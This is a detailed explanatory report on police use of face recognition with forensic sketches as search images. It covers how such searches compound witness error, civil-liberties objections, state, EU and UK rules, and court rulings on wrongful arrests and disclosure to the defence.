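In the cases where the search image is known, it was a camera picture or an ID photograph. Searching with a sketch would make some of the same errors more likely. The software would return the closest faces even if the offender were not in the gallery, and an officer might mistake a high similarity score for the probability of a match.

The line-up would be even less independent after a sketch search, because the search image and the identification could both come from the same witness's memory. In Dillon's case, the search image came from a camera and the identification came from the manager's memory. If a witness wrongly remembered a narrow jaw, the artist would draw one, the software would favour people with narrow jaws, and the witness would recognise the jaw in the line-up. The sketch, the search result and the identification would look like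 three pieces of evidence, but all would be based on the same mistaken memory.

A second witness who had not helped with the sketch would be a better check, because they might remember the jaw correctly and reject the candidate. But if the sketch was accurate and the candidate looked like the offender, the second witness could make the same mistake as the first.

Police working from a sketch would also lose one way to clear an innocent person. They could have checked the restaurant's video for Dillon's scar, but a scar missing from a sketch proves little. Work and bank records, like those in Richardson's and Lipps's cases, would still help.

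Officers might be more cautious about a match if it came from a pencil drawing rather than a photograph, but an investigating officer who received only a name and a percentage wouldn't know which had been used.

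## Civil-liberties arguments, laws and court rulings

More careful investigation would probably have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests, but it would not satisfy every critic of face searches. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, restates the EFF's view that the technology is too dangerous for police "whether it is fully accurate or not". Better software or stricter procedures could answer the objections that depend on mistakes, but other objections would remain even if every match were correct.

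### Objections that depend on error

*Flawed Face Data*, the Georgetown center's 2019 study, compares editing a probe image to redrawing a fingerprint. Discovering that an examiner had drawn in a print's missing ridges could lead to a review of thousands of cases. The comparison is fair in that both practices alter the image, but fingerprint examiners testify that a print belongs to someone, while most police departments say a face match is only a lead. The comparison is strongest where officers treat that lead as an identification.

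Such objections could weaken if tests on real forensic sketches showed that searches rarely led police to innocent people. Legislators would then have a reason to reconsider a ban on such searches. Sketch searches are less likely than photograph searches to become that accurate, and they can't be perfect, because no software can recover a detail that the witness forgot.

### Objections that would remain if matching were perfect

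A face search compares the probe with everyone in the gallery, including people whom police have no reason to suspect. *Perpetual Lineup*, an earlier report from the Georgetown center, points out that mugshot galleries contain many people who were never convicted. One of its examples is Chris Wilson, whom police arrested for peaceful civil disobedience. In England, the High Court ruled in 2012 that the Metropolitan Police's policy of keeping custody photographs of unconvicted people was unlawful. Since a government review in 2017, unconvicted people have been able to ask police to delete their photographs, but that helps only those who know that police still have the picture.

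Even perfect software would reproduce past differences in whom police arrest. Suppose a city has 100,000 people from one group, 30,000 of whom have mugshots, and 900,000 other people, 70,000 of whom have mugshots. If offenders are as likely to have a mugshot as anyone else in their group, the software would find 30% of offenders from the first group and about 8% of the others. The real difference would probably be smaller, because offenders in both groups are more likely than their neighbours to have been arrested before.

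Adding driving-licence photographs would remove much of that difference, because most adults have a licence. But it would also let police search the faces of nearly everyone, using pictures they provided to drive. A legislature can't fully answer both objections. A larger gallery would also contain more strangers who resemble any given sketch.

Clearview AI has copied about 60 billion images from the web, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*. Someone could be in that gallery because a friend posted a picture from a party.

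Defenders can argue reasonably that a single search does no harm by itself, since the software only calculates a number for each comparison, nobody looks at the millions of low-scoring photographs, and the people in them never know. This argument doesn't cover later uses of the same gallery. The model policy from Maryland State Police addresses one such use by barring people who receive certain personal information under the state's records law from giving it to federal agents for immigration enforcement without a court's warrant.

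Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, also object that Maryland police did not tell the court about the face match when they obtained a warrant for Kimberlee Williams. That omission would matter even if the match had been correct, because defendants can challenge whether a search was lawful, as well as whether it identified the right person, only if they know about it.

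Greater accuracy strengthens the objection that people may stay away from lawful protests if police can reliably name everyone in a video of one, and that a network of cameras could follow a person from place to place. The Maryland General Assembly's *Chapter 808 (Senate Bill 182)* (2024) therefore forbids police from analysing images of people engaged in constitutionally protected activity unless police reasonably suspect those people of a crime.

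### What sketches add

Police need an image of the suspect to search with a photograph, which largely limits searches to crimes near a camera. With sketches, any crime with a witness could lead to a search that compares everyone in the gallery with a face drawn from only a verbal description. If a force searched 273 sketches, the number the NYPD produced in 2012, against a gallery as large as Florida's 38.5 million images, the software would make about 10.5 billion comparisons.

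Unlike a camera image, a sketch is also not evidence that somebody with that face was at the scene, because the witness may have invented the attacker. A dishonest witness could describe someone they know, such as a former partner. If the software then ranked that person first, the result might look like independent support for the accusation, even though the face came from the witness.

Sketches add much less when police track protests and people's movements, because police would already have pictures of the people they wanted to follow.

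Requiring a warrant would not necessarily filter out bad sketches. *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment* (Ferguson, 2021) proposes banning general face surveillance and requiring a warrant based on probable cause before police identify a face. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and arrests. Police could show a judge a camera image of someone committing the crime. If they had only a sketch, they could show that a crime had probably happened, but not that the drawing looked like the offender. The judge would have to ask how well the witness saw the face and how long they waited before describing it.

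### The case for police use

The first of three main arguments supporters can make for sketch searches is that police make sketches mainly for serious crimes. This is plausible, because a drawing requires an interview and often hours of work, and 273 sketches is a small number for a city the size of New York. Critics can reply that the work involved, not the law, sets this limit, and that police in Goodyear, Arizona, already use ChatGPT to revise a suspect's face in minutes. A mistake also does more harm when the charge is serious, because a court is more likely to keep the accused in jail before trial.

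Maryland law allows police to run face searches only for listed crimes, including violent crimes, human trafficking, child abuse, stalking and some weapons offences. Ordinary shoplifting and cheque fraud are not on the list. However, the list also covers crimes that pose a "substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security", a broad category that leaves police some discretion.

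The second argument is that a search result is only an investigative lead. That rule would prevent many wrongful arrests if officers always followed it, but Guariglia replies that they routinely ignore it. The Washington Post found that 15 of 23 departments had made arrests without independent evidence, which supports the claim that this is common, though not that most officers do it. *Flawed Face Data* describes a case in which NYPD officers put a man in a line-up solely because of a face search and arrested him after the witness chose him. In another case, officers texted a witness a single photograph and made an arrest after the witness confirmed it. The NYPD's guide required "additional investigative steps" but did not define them.

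A department that follows the rule strictly addresses only the objections based on error. The search still includes everyone in the gallery, and police may question the people at the top of the list or put them in a line-up without arresting them.

The third argument, that a sketch search might solve a case in which police have no other evidence, is the most important. But without other evidence police cannot check the result, and these are the cases in which they are most tempted to search. The argument is stronger for cases in which police have evidence but no name, such as a rape investigation with DNA from an unknown man. A sketch search could then suggest people to test, and DNA tests would clear the innocent ones.

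The intrusion on privacy would depend on how many people police had to test. FaceSketchID listed the right person among 200 candidates for fewer than 20% of forensic sketches, even with every offender in the gallery. At that rate, police might have to test up to 2,000 people across ten cases to find at most about two offenders. They could first exclude anyone who was in prison or far away at the time of the crime, but they would still be asking many people for DNA only because those people resembled a drawing.

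Public examples of success mostly concern photographs. The Security Industry Association's *Maryland Set to Enact Nation's Strongest Regulations for Law Enforcement Use* (2024) credits face searches with "many documented successes" and calls them indispensable against child exploitation and trafficking. It also quotes the director of Maryland's association of police chiefs and sheriffs supporting the bill, which bans sketch searches. Police leaders evidently did not consider sketch searches important enough to oppose the bill.

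### Searches after a crime and live scanning

Unlike a search after a crime, live scanning captures everyone who passes a camera and compares each face with a watch list of people police want to find. If 10,000 people walk past and the list has 5,000 photographs, the software makes 50 million comparisons. Live scanning also links any match to a place and time, so it carries a greater risk of tracking than a search after a crime.

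The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, drafted minimum requirements for state and local laws that separate identification from surveillance. Its framework covers attempts to identify a suspect, witness or victim from an image, and excludes surveillance using live or recorded video. If the exclusion applied only to live video, police could still track someone by searching yesterday's footage from every camera in a city.

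In a third kind of use, an officer uses a phone to photograph someone and search for their name. The Metropolitan Police has begun a trial with 100 officers, according to Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), a news digest. The digest also reports that Merseyside Police will introduce live scanning in Liverpool with Home Office money.

Police could in principle add a composite to a live watch list, and cameras would then flag passers-by who resembled it. Officers at the scene might stop a flagged person before anyone had time to check the match.

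### Which rules restrict the probe

Most face recognition laws regulate who may run a search, which crimes it may be used for, or what police may do with a match. Few restrict the kind of image police may submit.

| Rule | Sketch as a probe | Live scanning by police | Arrest based only on a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State law | Banned | Needs a warrant, an emergency or, for missing or dead people, a court order | Banned |
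| Maryland law | Banned in criminal investigations | Banned in criminal investigations | Banned |
| Detroit settlement | Main terms do not address it | Main terms do not address it | Banned, even if a line-up follows directly from the match |
| EU AI Act | No specific rule | Banned in public places, with exceptions | Banned under its high-risk rules |
| England and Wales | No specific statute | Allowed under general law and police guidance | No specific statute |

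In Washington law, the rule just before the ban on face recognition from sketches allows police to combine a face match with other lawfully obtained evidence to establish probable cause (FindLaw, *Use for surveillance, real-time identification, or persistent tracking*). The match cannot be the sole basis, according to a summary by Washington State (2023).

Maryland's ban has stronger consequences. If police search with a sketch, prosecutors generally cannot use the result or any evidence that came from it, unless a recognised exception applies. Anyone can sue a department to make it follow the law. The ban does not restrict attempts to identify missing or dead people, so police could probably search with an artist's reconstruction of an unidentified body. Each year, departments must publish how many searches they ran and for what types of crime, but not what kinds of image they used, so the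 reports may not reveal a forbidden sketch search.

Maryland also requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" to support a match, and forbids police from telling a witness before a line-up that software picked out the suspect. Neither rule specifies whether the line-up counts as independent evidence. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams is clearer. It bars police from arresting someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up, and requires them to have independent evidence connecting the person to the crime before they hold the line-up. The city also agreed to train officers and to review cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

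Detroit's rule would prevent the same witness from supplying the drawing and then confirming the match, which is the worst problem with a sketch search. But it binds only that city's police. Other departments have settled without creating a general rule. For example, a Louisiana department agreed to pay $200,000 to a man it had wrongly jailed, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*.

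Some cities have tried banning face recognition completely, which rules out searches with sketches or any other image. In 2019, San Francisco barred its departments, including the police, from using it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers there and in Austin, Texas, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

According to CaraComp, 15 states had enacted limits on police face identification by the end of 2024, and seven forbid arrests based only on a match. A Utah law reproduced by FindLaw requires a trained employee to compare the faces and get a second opinion before reporting a probable match, though this would not correct an inaccurate sketch.

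Accuracy requirements are even less useful for sketches. The model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups, but leaves the percentage for each department to fill in. NIST's current evaluations use photographs, so software could meet a 99% standard and still fail with most sketches.

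The European Union's AI Act (2024) focuses on live scanning. Since February 2025, it has banned police from using live face identification in public places, except for purposes such as finding kidnapping victims, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in specified serious crimes. Even then, police may use it only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for, so a sketch of an unknown offender probably would not qualify. The Act also bans systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or camera footage.

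For searches after a crime, the Act generally requires approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours. It exempts the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. Police could argue that a sketch search qualifies for this exemption, while a defendant could reply that a witness's memory is not a verifiable fact. It is also uncertain whether an embedding made from a drawing counts as a person's biometric data. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

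British police have relied on general policing powers, data-protection and human-rights law, and national guidance when using face recognition. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list and where to place the cameras. The government began a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025. The civil-liberties group Liberty has complained that each force can choose how to use the technology. That complaint also applies to searches using composites, which at least one force has carried out.

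### The Osorio case

The clearest ruling on what police may do with a match came from Kentucky in November 2026. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) gives the most detailed chronology. On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, apparently using a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused, and the man left. Detective Ryan Kilmer then ran a search using a still from the bank's security video.

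The software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a picture from another man's Facebook profile. The lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. It alleges that Osorio and the man in the video were both Black and had facial hair, but that their haircuts, head shapes and facial features differed.

Kilmer applied for an arrest warrant without mentioning face recognition, writing that he had identified the suspect with "investigatory tools". Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where a grand jury indicted him for forgery. He left jail on bond on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May, after Osorio proved that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man was at the bank. Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution in January 2026.

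Kilmer asked the court to dismiss the suit and claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused both requests. According to ID Tech, he ruled that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Uniting Now reports that the judge compared trusting an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers.

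The software returned at least two men as possible matches, and the detective chose one. This makes the ruling more useful for other face searches, including those with sketches, because the officer is still responsible for deciding whether there is enough evidence.

The ruling is preliminary, because on a request to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still win if the evidence shows he had other grounds for the arrest. CaraComp writes that the court found Kilmer had broken department policy, but ID Tech attributes that claim to the complaint. The decision does not bind other judges, and an appeals court could reverse it.

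Judge Meredith did not have to decide how much corroboration is enough, a question that matters more for most of the known wrongful arrests. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy, a federal judge in Michigan, had reached a different result in a case brought by Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police had arrested Woodruff for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, after a face search and a line-up in which the victim chose her photograph. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Levy found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but dismissed the suit against the officer because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause.

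If a line-up is enough corroboration, the Kentucky rule would not cover the known wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the person the software had suggested. The two decisions do not formally conflict, because their facts differ. The same federal appeals court covers Kentucky and Michigan, so an appeal in either kind of case could settle the question for both states.

New Jersey lawmakers are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. Such a bill could define in advance what counts as corroboration, instead of leaving that to lawsuits by people police have already jailed.

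An Ohio murder case raises the same issue for searches of a home. Judge Richard McMonagle threw out evidence against Qeyeon Tolbert because police had relied on a Clearview match to get the search warrant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. He compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough for a warrant by itself. Excluding the evidence gives police a strong reason to investigate before seeking a warrant, but if the match was correct, it could also help a murderer avoid conviction. The case was before an appeals court in April 2026, when the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers filed a brief (NACDL, 2026).

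### What police must tell the defence

Courts have disagreed about how much defendants are entitled to know about a face search. In 2018, a Florida appeals court upheld the conviction of Willie Allen Lynch, who had not received the other photographs that the search returned. The court said he could not show that the people in them resembled him, and so could not show that the photographs would have helped his defence, although he would have needed the photographs to show any resemblance.

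A New Jersey appeals court took a broader view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police investigating an armed robbery had sent video to the NYPD, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked his photograph. The court ruled that he was entitled to information about the software and its error rates, the original probe image and any edited versions, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. It reasoned that he needed this material to test the reliability of the search and to argue that someone else was guilty.

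Where a statute requires disclosure, defendants do not have to argue for it. Washington requires police to give defendants timely notice of a face search. Maryland requires prosecutors to name each system and database used and to disclose the results that led to further investigation. If courts read that last requirement narrowly, the defence might receive only the candidate police pursued, and not others who looked equally like the probe image. *Facial Recognition Technology in Maryland Criminal Cases* (Berman, 2026) suggests that Maryland's rules on evidence could influence courts elsewhere.

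Telling jurors about a sketch search would change how they understood the drawing. Jurors who did not know about the search might see a sketch that closely resembled the defendant and think an innocent person was unlikely to look so much like it. If they learned that software had picked the defendant from millions of people because of that resemblance, they would know that the resemblance was a result of the search and not a coincidence that pointed to guilt.
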